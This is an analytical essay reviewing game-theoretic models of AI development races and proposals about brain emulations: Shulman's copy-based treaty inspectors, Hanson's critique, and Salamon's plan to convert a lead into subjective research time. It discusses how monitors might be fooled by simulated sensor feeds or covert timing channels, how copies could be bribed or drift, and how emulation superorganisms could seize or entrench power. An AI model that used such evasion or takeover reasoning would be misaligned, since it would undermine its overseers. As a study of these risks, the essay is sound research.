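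The model also treats all safety work as a delay. Some precautions, such as testing whether a system does what its users ask, may make a product more useful and help a team compete, so teams would have less reason to cut them. The model further assumes that a team gains as much progress from dropping its last precaution as from dropping its first. In practice, a team might save a lot of time by skipping one slow test and almost none by skipping the rest.

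Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that one could refine the model by making information about capabilities uncertain, varying the enmity between different pairs of teams, or letting the race unfold over time. *To regulate or not*, a 2019 paper, models a race over many rounds of development. Developers who ignore safety move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but they risk a setback that affects only themselves. That assumption suits a failed product better than the case the 2013 model was meant to cover, a catastrophe that harms everyone.

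### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model a race between two states in which chance also affects the outcome. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is called the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and more than 99% of the time if m is 50. As m becomes very large, the leader's safety approaches its value in the 2013 model, the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

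They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more. If the outcome is mostly luck, a state has little to gain from cutting corners.

Luck also narrows the set of races to which the 2013 warning about information applies. In an example with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above about 6, and is safer below that. Two states that know they are equally capable have the most to gain from cutting corners in a decisive race, so they also become careful fastest when luck matters more. A state that knows it is weak, but doesn't know how strong its rival is, responds more slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that governments should prefer openness about capabilities early in a technology's development, when nobody knows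 which efforts will succeed, but that secrecy is safer near the end or in a well-established field.

They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a state may run dangerous tests and still lose. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state receives less of the benefit of its own care and so takes less. With enmity at 1 and no information about capabilities, states choose half as much safety when both contribute equally to the risk as when only the winner's choice counts, unless the maximum safety level of 1 limits their choice. The type of government can also matter, since a democracy that is especially anxious to avoid a disaster will still take less care against an autocratic rival than against another democracy.

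Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated their results with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had over 1,000. The United States was only slightly behind when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, but it then gave new priority to a satellite programme that President Eisenhower had not been rushing. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race.

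These cases show that beliefs about a rival's progress can change how fast a state develops a technology. They are weaker evidence about accidents, since developing missiles and satellites didn't risk a disaster for everyone. The missile case also involved a deliberate bluff, so it doesn't show what secrecy alone would have done.

The atomic bomb fits the model better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States was spending heavily on building one and giving less weight to safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this change to rising decisiveness. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so greater enmity could explain it too.

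### When rivals can watch and respond

Each team in the 2013 model chooses only once, whereas real competitors can slow down, see whether their rivals do the same, and speed up again if they don't. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied when states use a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. They found that as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

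In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when competitors can adjust their speed. They imagine two firms that develop AI while safety research advances at a constant rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. Let λ be the average risk of disaster per unit of time if the firms race, where the average is defined by its effect on profits.

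If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because each gains more by racing. If λ is above (1 − g)α, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race at full speed regardless of what the other does. Between these values, the firms might race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. For example, if g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, both outcomes are possible when λ is between 0.5 and 1. The one-shot race with public capabilities that Emery-Xu and colleagues studied has only one equilibrium, so trust can't change its outcome in this way.

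Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its progress for a time L. A firm that breaks the safe pace can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. When the risk is in the middle range, the firms keep to the safe pace only if L is short enough. They might therefore benefit from letting outsiders, such as the AI evaluation organisation METR, track their unreleased systems.

This only appears to contradict the 2013 warning about information, because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues modelled teams that learn how strong their rivals are but cannot respond to what those rivals do next. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that learn whether a rival is keeping to a safe pace and can retaliate if it isn't. An outside evaluator might reveal both kinds of information. Learning that a rival has kept its word could calm a race, while learning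 that it is only just behind could intensify it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the competitors have agreed on anything they could check.

Even knowledge of a rival's conduct can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that can stop for good but can't be sure whether their rival would ever stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make the firms less willing to stop early. Each would prefer to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster detection shortens the wait for that proof. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is faster still, because the rival will then quickly follow.

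### How much fear of disaster helps

Whether competitors restrain themselves also depends on how bad they think a disaster would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let the harm from a disaster exceed the value of victory. They presented this as an addition to earlier models, but the 2013 payoffs can already represent it, because only their relative sizes affect what a team does. Suppose that victory is worth 1, a rival's victory 1 − W and a disaster −C. Rescaling these payoffs so that a disaster is worth 0 and victory 1 makes enmity W/(1 + C). If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and C is 3, enmity is 0.25, and a leader who is 0.3 ahead can take every precaution.

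Enmity in the 2013 model depends on both how hostile rivals are to each other and how much they fear a disaster. It therefore falls when rivals come to fear a disaster more, even if they remain just as hostile. This makes persuading governments that the danger is real another way to slow a race, alongside building trust.

Roussel and colleagues also depart from the 2013 model by giving each state only two options. It can pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In some conditions both states would prefer to pause together, but neither wants to pause alone. In others the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. If the danger seems great enough, both pause without needing to trust each other.

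*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper from 2025, gives a bleaker analysis. If a catastrophe would harm every player equally, the harm cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy their systems, so greater harm doesn't hold them back. Fear of a shared disaster restrains a competitor only to the extent that its own decision changes the odds. The harm doesn't cancel out in the 2013 model because the follower can overtake only by making a disaster more likely than it would have been under the leader.

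All of these models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. A 2026 experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a game that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. It tested whether people responded mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind drove people to choose unsafe development. This agrees with the 2013 model, in which the team that is behind takes less care when two teams know each other's strength, although the participants had far less to lose than governments do.

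## Treaty inspection by copied emulations: Shulman in 2010

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep to a safe pace only if neither can hide its progress for long. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman suggested that governments with emulations could stop each other from hiding things by sending copies of them as inspectors into each other's territory.

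The treaty proposal takes up one paragraph near the end of the paper. Most of the paper is about why emulations that accept deletion would outcompete the rest, first within a country and then between countries. The proposal depends on that argument, because the qualities that would make such emulations good workers and soldiers would also make them good inspectors.

### Why copies that accept deletion are worth more

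Shulman thought an operator might multiply output severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour by starting every copy from a worker's best saved moment, with no time lost to fatigue, boredom or sleep. For a longer job, the operator could let one copy study the material, save that copy, and divide the remaining work among short-lived copies of the new save.

That gain comes only once, and Shulman expected more from experiments on the emulations themselves. A developer could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help, and each success would be the starting point for further trials. Deleting the failures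 would free computing power for those trials. Some improvements would work only on copies of the same brain, so a large family of copies would keep increasing its lead over outsiders.

The same methods produce trust, because all copies of one saved state start with the same motives and loyalties. A government could give some copies psychological tests and staged temptations, monitor their software as they responded, and then start its actual officials from the same saved state. Copies would normally diverge as they had different experiences, but members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted before that happened.

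This is a much better check than any employer can make on a human recruit, but testers can only stage the situations they think of. If a rival finds an argument or a bribe that the testers missed, and it works on one copy, it will probably work on all of them.

Shulman pointed out that many people already hold views that would let them agree to this. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and a copy can carry that on. More than a third of the philosophers who responded to a 2009 survey accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deleting a day-old copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Others might think of deletion as death and accept it anyway,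 as some soldiers accept death for their country.

Shulman acknowledged that the survey asked only about a person's successor, whereas a superorganism's members must also care about copies who exist alongside them. But a developer needs only one skilled person who agrees, because it can then make as many copies of that person as its computers can run.

In a January 2010 seminar in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to any software that could replace human workers. This wider version is plausible with respect to productivity, since people can also copy and delete AI built from scratch. The case for trusting the copies is stronger for emulations, because the testers start with a person whose motives they roughly understand.

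### Countries that permit such copies and countries that ban them

In an unregulated market, owners would keep copying emulations until an emulation's wages only just covered the cost of its hardware. A family of emulations with even a modest productivity advantage could then outbid the others for hardware, and emulations that refused deletion could no longer afford to run.

A government might forbid this, but Shulman thought the authorities might be unable to enforce the ban without emulated police officers, who might themselves have to belong to a superorganism to keep their values stable. He also thought the ban would be expensive if other countries had no such rule.

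The economic disadvantage of a ban depends on how fast economies grow. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, and a ban makes one economy take 25% longer to double. If the permissive country's economy doubles every four weeks and the other's every five, the permissive country's will be twice as large as the other after 20 weeks and six times as large after a year. At roughly present growth rates, with doubling times of 20 and 25 years, a twofold difference takes a century to develop. Governments today can tolerate a costly regulation for decades, but with emulations they might have only months before it affected the balance of power.

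Shulman thought the bans would then collapse in one of several ways. Other countries might abandon them to keep up. The permissive country might spread its values as its influence grew, or impose them by force. With a large enough lead, it could disarm everyone else. He concluded that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless a singleton could control the competition.

The conclusion is only as reliable as the growth estimate, which Shulman took from Hanson's economic models. Cheap labour can't double an economy every month if mines, power stations and chip factories take years to build. If the permissive country doubled once a year, its rival would have five years before it fell behind by half, which is enough time to negotiate. The gap also depends on what the rival bans. A country that allows emulations but protects them from deletion keeps most of the labour. If it gave up only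 a one-off fourfold gain in output, it would be two doublings behind, or eight weeks at Shulman's estimated growth rate. The gap would keep growing if it also gave up the compounding gains from experiments.

### An attacker that can replace its dead

Superorganisms would also change what a state is willing to risk. Shulman imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by individuals who care mainly about their own survival. Either could destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants.

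For a self-concerned individual, an attack means a 90% chance of death. If she values death at 0 and continued peace at 1, she would support the attack only if she valued victory at more than 10. In a superorganism, the 90% who die are copies of minds it has saved elsewhere. It can restart them once it has built new computers, partly with the spoils of war. Shulman thought it would regard the loss as no worse than its everyday deletions and replacements.

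At the growth rates he assumed, an attacker that lost nine tenths of its economic capacity would recover in about three months. Its economy would have to grow tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings of four weeks each.

This assumes that the surviving tenth can grow as fast as the whole did, which is doubtful if the retaliation hits chip factories and power stations. A victim that understood its enemy would target those, along with the archives of saved minds, to threaten what the superorganism does value. Biological citizens of the attacking country would die too, so a government that answered to them would still have reason to hold back. The example is therefore most convincing for a state where the emulations hold power. It also concerns deliberate war rather than accident risk, since a catastrophe that destroyed every copy and archive would be as bad for a superorganism as for anyone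 else.

If both powers consisted of superorganisms, neither could rely on the threat of losing 90% to restrain the other, and each would have a reason to strike first. That would make a treaty more valuable, and Shulman's inspection scheme is meant for two such states.

### How the inspections would work

In his example, two states distrust each other, and copies from a different superorganism staff each government. They would like to restrict the development of dangerous technology, but an agreement would founder without inspection and enforcement. The scheme has six parts, each of which deals with a different obstacle:

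1. Both states contribute copies of their own emulations to every monitoring team. Neither has to believe the other's reports, because its own copies see the same evidence. This works only if each state can trust its own copies, which is why the testing and the short working lives matter.
2. The team runs inside a program that protects its members from tampering, and the program is open source, so both states can read the code. Otherwise the host could simply edit the inspectors' memories. Reading the code doesn't prove that a particular machine is running it, though, so the states also need hardware that nobody has secretly altered. Eckersley and Sandberg took up the problem of securing such computers in 2013.
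3. All members examine the same feeds from cameras and other sensors. The host can't show its own copies one thing and the foreign copies another. But an emulation knows only what its inputs tell it, and a host with enough skill might feed the whole team a simulated laboratory. Somebody has to vouch for the sensors.
4. Each member has an independent way to alert the outside world. Neither the host's copies nor a majority of the team can suppress a report. Since a host might cut the connection, the states would probably have to treat a missing all-clear message as an alarm.
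5. Messages are short and public, so inspectors can't hide stolen secrets in them. A daily report that can only be "compliant" or "violation" carries one bit of information, and a year of such reports adds up to 365 bits, or about 46 characters of text. The reports would also have to go out at fixed times, because a spy can use the timing of a message as a code.
6. The states regularly return the team to a saved state. The inspectors then forget whatever secrets they have seen, along with any bribes, threats or friendships that might have changed their loyalties. Each state needs proof that nobody kept another copy of what the inspectors knew.

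The last two parts address the problem that human inspectors can't help remembering what they see in a rival's laboratory. The host therefore limits what they may see, which makes the inspection less reliable. An emulated inspector that can say almost nothing while on duty and forgets everything afterwards could look almost anywhere. Shulman thought this would let a country admit foreign monitors without fearing that their knowledge would help someone attack it, except as punishment for breaking the treaty.

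Forgetting has a drawback that Shulman didn't discuss. A team that starts afresh every morning won't notice a facility that adds a few machines each month, and it can't learn from a trick that fooled it yesterday. It could leave notes for its successors, but notes can carry secrets, so the two states would have to agree on what the team may write down.

Besides visiting laboratories, the monitors in Shulman's proposal would observe and test everyone in the world for violations of the treaty. Monitoring would need to be this broad because anyone with a stolen copy and a computer could restart a forbidden project. Few governments or citizens would call this arms control in the usual sense.

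### When rivals could use it

Both states in the example already have emulations they trust. A state without any would have to rely on its rival's copies or send human inspectors, who couldn't keep up with emulations that think a thousand times faster. So the scheme can't prevent the race to build the first emulation and could only limit what states do afterwards.

The two sides also need to be roughly equal, because a state that is far ahead gains little by admitting inspectors. This requirement conflicts with Shulman's account of competition. If economies double every few weeks, rivals that start out equal may not stay equal for long, and they would have to agree on the program, the hardware and the saved states before one of them gained a large lead. Emulated diplomats might negotiate faster than human ones, but they would need computers they could trust to run on before the treaty had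 produced any.

Hardware could also delay the scheme. Shulman suggested that within one jurisdiction there might be a police copy for every other resident. If computing power is the last requirement for emulation to be met, no government could run that many copies at first, though it might be able to monitor a few important sites.

Shulman argued that emulations would go to this trouble because uncontrolled competition would be dangerous for them too. When a small gain in productivity lets one group expand enormously and a small loss leaves another unable to pay for its computers, every group is under pressure to try risky alterations to its own software. An alteration might raise both output and the risk of insanity or a change of values. If one group adopts it, the others may have to follow. This resembles the 2013 race model, except that here the emulations would be experimenting on themselves.

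With enough rounds of this, Shulman warned, the population might end up with nothing that earlier humans or emulations would have valued. Competition to settle space could end similarly, with each group using nearly all its resources to travel faster. A treaty limiting these experiments would let all parties avoid this outcome, so he thought emulations would try to form a singleton if they could.

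### A treaty or a tyranny

States could end up with a singleton if they extended the inspections to more and more superorganisms, and Shulman did not claim that it would be a good one. A government could copy one saved mind billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that all thought alike. It could replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before it had time to change its mind.

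Shulman wrote that a government could use this power to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, enforce rules on experiments with emulations, or uphold a liberal democratic constitution. It could also use it to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". These uses would all rely on the same method and differ only in the values of the saved mind and of whoever chose it.

The word "permanent" is reasonable. Dictatorships have ended when soldiers refused to fire on crowds, when officials lost faith, or when a ruler died and his successors disagreed. A regime that restored its soldiers and officials from saved copies every day would prevent the first two, and one that kept a saved copy of the ruler might prevent the third.

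Shulman described the overall effect of superorganisms as a trade-off between two dangers that Bostrom had identified. One was that emulations with objectionable values might take over the world and impose them on everyone's future. The other was that competition among emulations might gradually eliminate happiness, humour and conscious experience. Superorganisms increase the first danger and reduce the second because they make a singleton easier to form. Shulman didn't estimate the size of either, so the paper gives no basis for saying whether superorganisms would be good on balance.

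Shulman suggested that, before any singleton exists, people try to make the first emulations benevolent "through careful selection, testing, and cultivation", in the hope that the superorganisms and the world order that grew from them would keep more human influence. Early choices would matter so much because later copies inherit them. If a project scanned one volunteer and made a billion copies, that person's character would affect world politics.

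It is hard to see who would follow this advice during a race. Shulman addressed it to "we" and named no institution that could carry it out. He expected the best candidates for emulation to combine useful skills with convenient views about identity and values, but careful selection takes time. A government in a hurry might settle for the skills and a willingness to accept deletion, and it might choose volunteers for their loyalty to the government rather than their kindness.

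### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, whose economic models Shulman relied on, replied in an October 2011 blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but denied that minds need shared values to get them.

Hanson noted that values are well integrated within one brain, less so in a family, and much less in a species. Similarly, teams and firms share values more than nations do. If sharing values were easy and very useful, he argued, evolution and competition should have produced more of it on large scales. Even perfectly matched values don't guarantee good coordination, since many other things affect it.

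Hanson then questioned whether one can keep values fixed while everything else about a mind changes. He read Shulman as treating values like a small file that every part of a large system could easily share. Hanson doubted that anyone could separate values so neatly from the rest of a mind. When parts of a system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences might take a lot of resources.

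Restarting everyone from one saved state avoids this drift, but Hanson thought it would greatly reduce innovation. A copy that spends years on one task learns things the original doesn't know, and there may be no easy way to merge what a thousand specialists have learned into one mind. The best all-rounder may be much worse at each job than the best specialist. Evolution has already shaped people to work in loyal teams, so selecting for extreme loyalty might also weaken something else, such as mental agility.

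Finally, he argued that emulations could get most of the gains that Shulman described through property rights, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Such deals would favour people who accept them peacefully, but would not require devotion to a group. Emulations would already need property rights to protect themselves from theft or enslavement by other families, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would cost little extra.

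Hanson thought Shulman had shown, at most, that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than human ones. He conceded that many workers might be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that such copies would find it a little easier to agree. He also suspected that the Singularity Institute's interest in building one ruling mind had distracted Shulman from how emulations would live. That interest may explain why Shulman chose the question, but it isn't evidence against his answer.

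Hanson's objections are strongest against the claim that superorganisms would take over a market, and weaker when applied to states. Contracts between firms work because courts can enforce them, but no court can make a nuclear power honour a treaty. Part of Shulman's case for shared values was that they let copies cooperate without such an authority. Hanson quoted the war example but didn't explain how contracts would restrain the attacker, and he didn't discuss the inspection scheme.

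The scheme also needs only small teams of recently started copies doing one narrow job for a short time, not a world of superorganisms. Hanson agreed that values are easiest to share at the smaller scale. The objection about innovation still applies, because inspectors who are repeatedly reset to a saved state will learn slowly, while the people hiding things from them learn at full speed.

Hanson later accepted much of this picture but kept his view of how society would hold together. The summary of *The Age of Em*, a talk on his book about a society of emulations, says he expected copies to form clans and the economy perhaps to double every month. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, reports that he doesn't expect copies to resist being "ended". It adds that rival cities, rich and poor clans, or fast and slow emulations might still come into conflict.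 If copies in Hanson's world also accept deletion calmly, Shulman's worry about an attacker that can replace its dead may apply even without a full superorganism. It may be enough that the people who decide on war expect their clan to survive it.

The computer engineer Wei Dai, writing about AI rather than emulation, gave the most developed answer to Hanson's point about scale. In *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list message, Dai (2008) compared two ways for companies to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and put up with not knowing what the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get employees to serve the owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AI systems.

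Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, extended this to copies. Summarising the post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah explained that coordination costs in a human company rise faster than the number of employees, which limits the company's size. If the employees are copies that all serve the same aims, much of that cost disappears, and one organisation could profitably run far more of the economy than any company does now. On this view, the historical pattern Hanson cited reflects the limits of human employees and is weak evidence about copies. Dai's argument doesn't require copies to merge their values, so it applies fairly well to emulations. It doesn't address Hanson's worry that specialists' values may drift as they learn different jobs.

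In a slightly earlier post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai questioned Hanson's hope that humans could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that machines able to merge their aims would not need those laws. Shulman's inspectors raise a similar concern, because they would let two governments of emulations trust each other without relying on any institution that also protects biological humans, unless the governments wrote such protection into the treaty.

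## Turning a lead into time for safety work: Salamon and Shulman in 2011

Shulman's inspectors would be useful only once several states had emulations. Salamon's 2011 talk, on joint work with Shulman, dealt with an earlier stage, when only one state has emulations. She argued that this state could use its lead to run emulated researchers very fast and have them work out how to build AI safely.

Salamon listed four conditions that she thought would be permanent once reached: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion and an uncontrolled one. A world with emulations isn't on the list, because emulated researchers would either go on to design AI or somehow bring research to a permanent stop. Salamon therefore treated emulation as a transitional stage and asked whether it would improve the chances of a good outcome. She thought it probably would, partly because a leader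 could use its lead to gain time for safety work.

### Four years into four thousand

Her example was the four-year American lead with the atomic bomb. At a thousandfold speed-up, a lead of that length becomes 4,000 subjective years "in which to design more careful safety measures". The sum is just the lead multiplied by the speed-up, so it is easy to see what happens with less generous assumptions:

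| Lead | 5 times human speed | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5 months | 8 years | 83 years |
| Six months | 2.5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| Four years | 20 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |

With a six-month lead and a hundredfold speed-up, each researcher still gets 50 years of subjective time, which is longer than most careers. The argument can therefore hold for a lead much shorter than the American one, as long as the speed-up is large.

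A subjective year is a year of thinking time for one researcher, so a project's total work also depends on how many researchers it runs. Suppose the leader has enough hardware for 1,000 emulations at human speed, and that doubling an emulation's speed doubles the hardware it needs. In four calendar years, the leader can run 1,000 researchers at human speed or one at 1,000 times that speed, and either way gets 4,000 researcher-years. Speed helps only with work that has to happen in order, such as a proof whose second step nobody can start before finishing the first. To give each member of a team of 100 4,000 subjective years in the same time, the leader would need hardware for 100,000 human-speed emulations. In Sandberg's 2014 model, if hardware is the last requirement to mature, a million dollars initially buys enough for at most one human-speed emulation, so the team's computers would cost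 at least $100 billion.

Some work, such as computer experiments, wouldn't speed up. A week-long experiment would last about 19 subjective years for a researcher running a thousand times faster than a person. Salamon counted it as an advantage that computers would be slow relative to the researchers, because researchers could keep track of the AI programs they were testing. In her conference abstract, she added that emulations with so much thinking time per unit of computing power would lean towards theory and away from brute force. That would help if researchers can solve the main safety problems on paper, but much less if they can find a system's faults only by running it.

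A leader would also lose part of its time to preparation. If it had a six-month lead and spent three months testing its first emulations, only three months would remain for safety research. Salamon proposed doing much of this preparation beforehand. Because psychologists already know a good deal about people, a project could prepare more thoroughly for emulations than for an unfamiliar kind of mind. Years before the first emulation runs, it could choose whom to scan and design institutions that give emulations good reasons to behave well.

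### How fast the researchers could run

Salamon made the speed-up conditional on plentiful hardware. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that this may not be enough. It estimates that emulations could run at most about five times as fast as humans, based on rough calculations its author made with the help of the AI model Claude.

The simulation's speed is limited because all parts of the simulated brain must stay in step. The computer updates every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all its processors have to finish one update before any can begin the next. At human speed, they have 100 microseconds for each update. At ten times human speed, they have 10 microseconds, but the calculations alone take about 11. At a hundred times, they have one microsecond, roughly the time a message takes to cross the network and back.

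In the memo's central estimate, a single emulation would occupy 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because its synapses need so much memory. At $2 per chip per hour, running one emulation through a four-year lead would cost about $1.4 billion. At the highest speed, the emulation would experience 20 subjective years in that time. One percent of the AI computing power that the memo projects for 2027 could run 50 emulations. Over four years, they would do 1,000 researcher-years of work, the same amount as 250 ordinary researchers.

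These figures assume current kinds of chip and a fairly detailed model of each neuron. Engineers might build faster machines for the purpose or find a coarser model that needs much less computing, though the memo's author doubted that a coarse model would reproduce how a person's beliefs and memories change over months or years. The memo doesn't rule out a thousandfold speed-up, but it does show that a large stock of cheap computers could give the leader many copies without making any of them fast, and Salamon's figure of 4,000 years depends on speed.

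An emulated researcher also has to learn. According to the memo, most brain simulations keep the strengths of the connections between neurons fixed, so an emulation built this way could form no new memories and might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. If its builders added rules for learning but got them slightly wrong, the copy might gradually become less like the original person, much as long-term drug use changes someone. A state that won the race with emulations like these would gain no time for research.

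### A rival with a stolen copy

The lead in Salamon's example ends when a rival builds its own emulations. It could end much sooner if the rival stole some, because emulations are files and the rival could run them without scanning a brain or developing any neuroscience.

To see how much theft matters, suppose that emulated researchers on both sides run a thousand times faster than people and need 100 subjective years to build a dangerous AI. Without theft, the rival gets emulations four years after the leader and finishes the AI about five weeks later, by which time the leader's researchers have had 4,100 subjective years. If the rival steals copies after six months, the leader's researchers have only 600 subjective years before the rival finishes. If it steals them on the first day, they have 100, the same as the rival's researchers.

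The thief also needs hardware. If it can speed up the stolen copies only a hundredfold, it needs a year to build the dangerous AI, and after a theft at six months the leader has 1,500 subjective years in all. So the leader can protect its time by keeping hardware away from rivals as well as by guarding the files. A stolen emulation might refuse to work for the thief, but the thief could restart it from the same saved state and try a different threat or promise each time.

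The first state to reach emulation may have no real lead if a rival is ahead in de novo AI. According to the memo, AI with roughly human abilities will probably arrive well before emulation, in which case the leader in emulation would be starting its safety research too late.

### Caution and loyalty

Even if Salamon's arithmetic is right, the leader might not spend its time on safety. It could have its researchers design weapons, or build AI at once to extend its lead. The 2013 race model offers some hope, because in it a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. But a government has to know that it is ahead. A state with emulations might rush if it suspected its rivals had them too, as the United States did with missiles in the late 1950s. It might also rush if it feared theft.

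The researchers also might not remain loyal over four thousand years, which is as long as a hundred 40-year careers. A manager who reviewed the work once a week would have 19 subjective years of it to review each time. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) raises a similar worry, that people may be unable to reason about simulations that run much faster than they do. Other emulations would probably need to supervise the work.

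Salamon thought that emulation made new kinds of supervision possible. Besides testing copies from one saved state, as Shulman had proposed in 2010, a project could place them in carefully designed roles, so that the institution behaved predictably even if its individual members didn't. She compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching them. She called the arrangement somewhat dystopian and allowed that moral objections might prevent anyone from using it. Fast, trusted copies could also watch over the later, less humanlike AI systems that the project built, another benefit listed in her abstract.

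*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) proposes a gentler approach, emulating a whole team of AI safety researchers at the same time in case one behaves unexpectedly. All would be volunteers who knew the risks. Different people are less likely than copies of one person to share a weakness, so they may be better at catching each other's mistakes. They would also be harder to coordinate than the related copies Shulman had described.

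Frequent restarts would keep the researchers loyal but, as with Shulman's inspectors, would also erase what they had learned. The longer the researchers think without interruption, the more the project gains from the speed-up, but the less it can rely on the tests they passed at the beginning.

### What two workshops thought

Salamon's abstract begins with an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the "vast majority" of whom believed, as she did, that emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. The Summit took place in New York that October, and Salamon gave the opening talk. *Singularity Summit 09* (2009), a blog post from the same month, noted that Sandberg's overview of the event summarised a discussion of emulation and AGI as somewhat competing routes.

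The abstract doesn't give the number of people polled or the wording of the question. One participant recalled online that almost everyone hoped emulation would come before AGI, including Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and all the Singularity Institute's people. In this account, the only dissenters were people building AGI who weren't working specifically on making it safe. They had a stake in their own approach, but they also knew the most about it. People could also hope for emulation first for reasons unrelated to a race.

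Without the number of replies or the response rate, the 2009 poll shows little more than that Salamon's view was common among the people who went to these meetings. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) gave both figures for an informal poll taken at a Future of Humanity Institute conference in January 2011, to which 35 people replied, about 41% of those asked.

Two years later the Singularity Institute tried to be more systematic by holding a two-day workshop after the 2011 Summit. Most of the institute took part, along with a few outsiders, and they discussed emulation for more than ten hours. In 2012 the institute published a short report of the participants' estimates. According to a passage that readers quoted online, the report gave a roughly 14% chance of a "win" if de novo AI came first. Dai thought even this was too hopeful and wondered whether the participants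 had counted partial successes, such as an AI that fills the universe with pleasure and nothing else.

The group tentatively advised against accelerating emulation technology. Its tiebreaker was the argument that acceleration would bring superintelligence sooner, so the verdict shows that participants valued having more years before a race, not that they thought a race to emulation would be worse than a race to AI. The report conceded that the exercise's design had many shortcomings, and one reader noticed that none of the participants seemed to be an academic neuroscientist.

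That gap matters because the group also concluded that neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before emulation. If it did, the leader would have no human researchers to speed up, and Salamon's plan could not start. A sceptical reader thought that borrowing from the brain would be almost as hard as designing AI without it. Another replied that evolution had already shaped neurons to produce intelligence, and that researchers would be able to simulate the brain's simpler parts long before the whole. Armstrong later remarked that the more people knew about neurobiology, the harder they generally thought it would be to get neuromorphic AI from a partial emulation. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that a workshop with more neuroscientists might have been less worried about neuromorphic AI.

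Interest in emulation as a safety measure continued after these meetings. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* mentions a more recent workshop that identified emulation as potentially the most useful contribution from neuroscience to AI safety, but also the least technically feasible.

### Would a race for emulation be fairer?

The 2012 report led to an online argument about whether safety-minded researchers should wait for brain emulation. Dai thought they had almost no chance of building safe AI without it, because so many hard problems remained. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because his results seemed to help the builders of unsafe AI as much as safety-minded researchers. He wanted to leave such work until emulation arrived, unless unsafe AI looked likely to come first.

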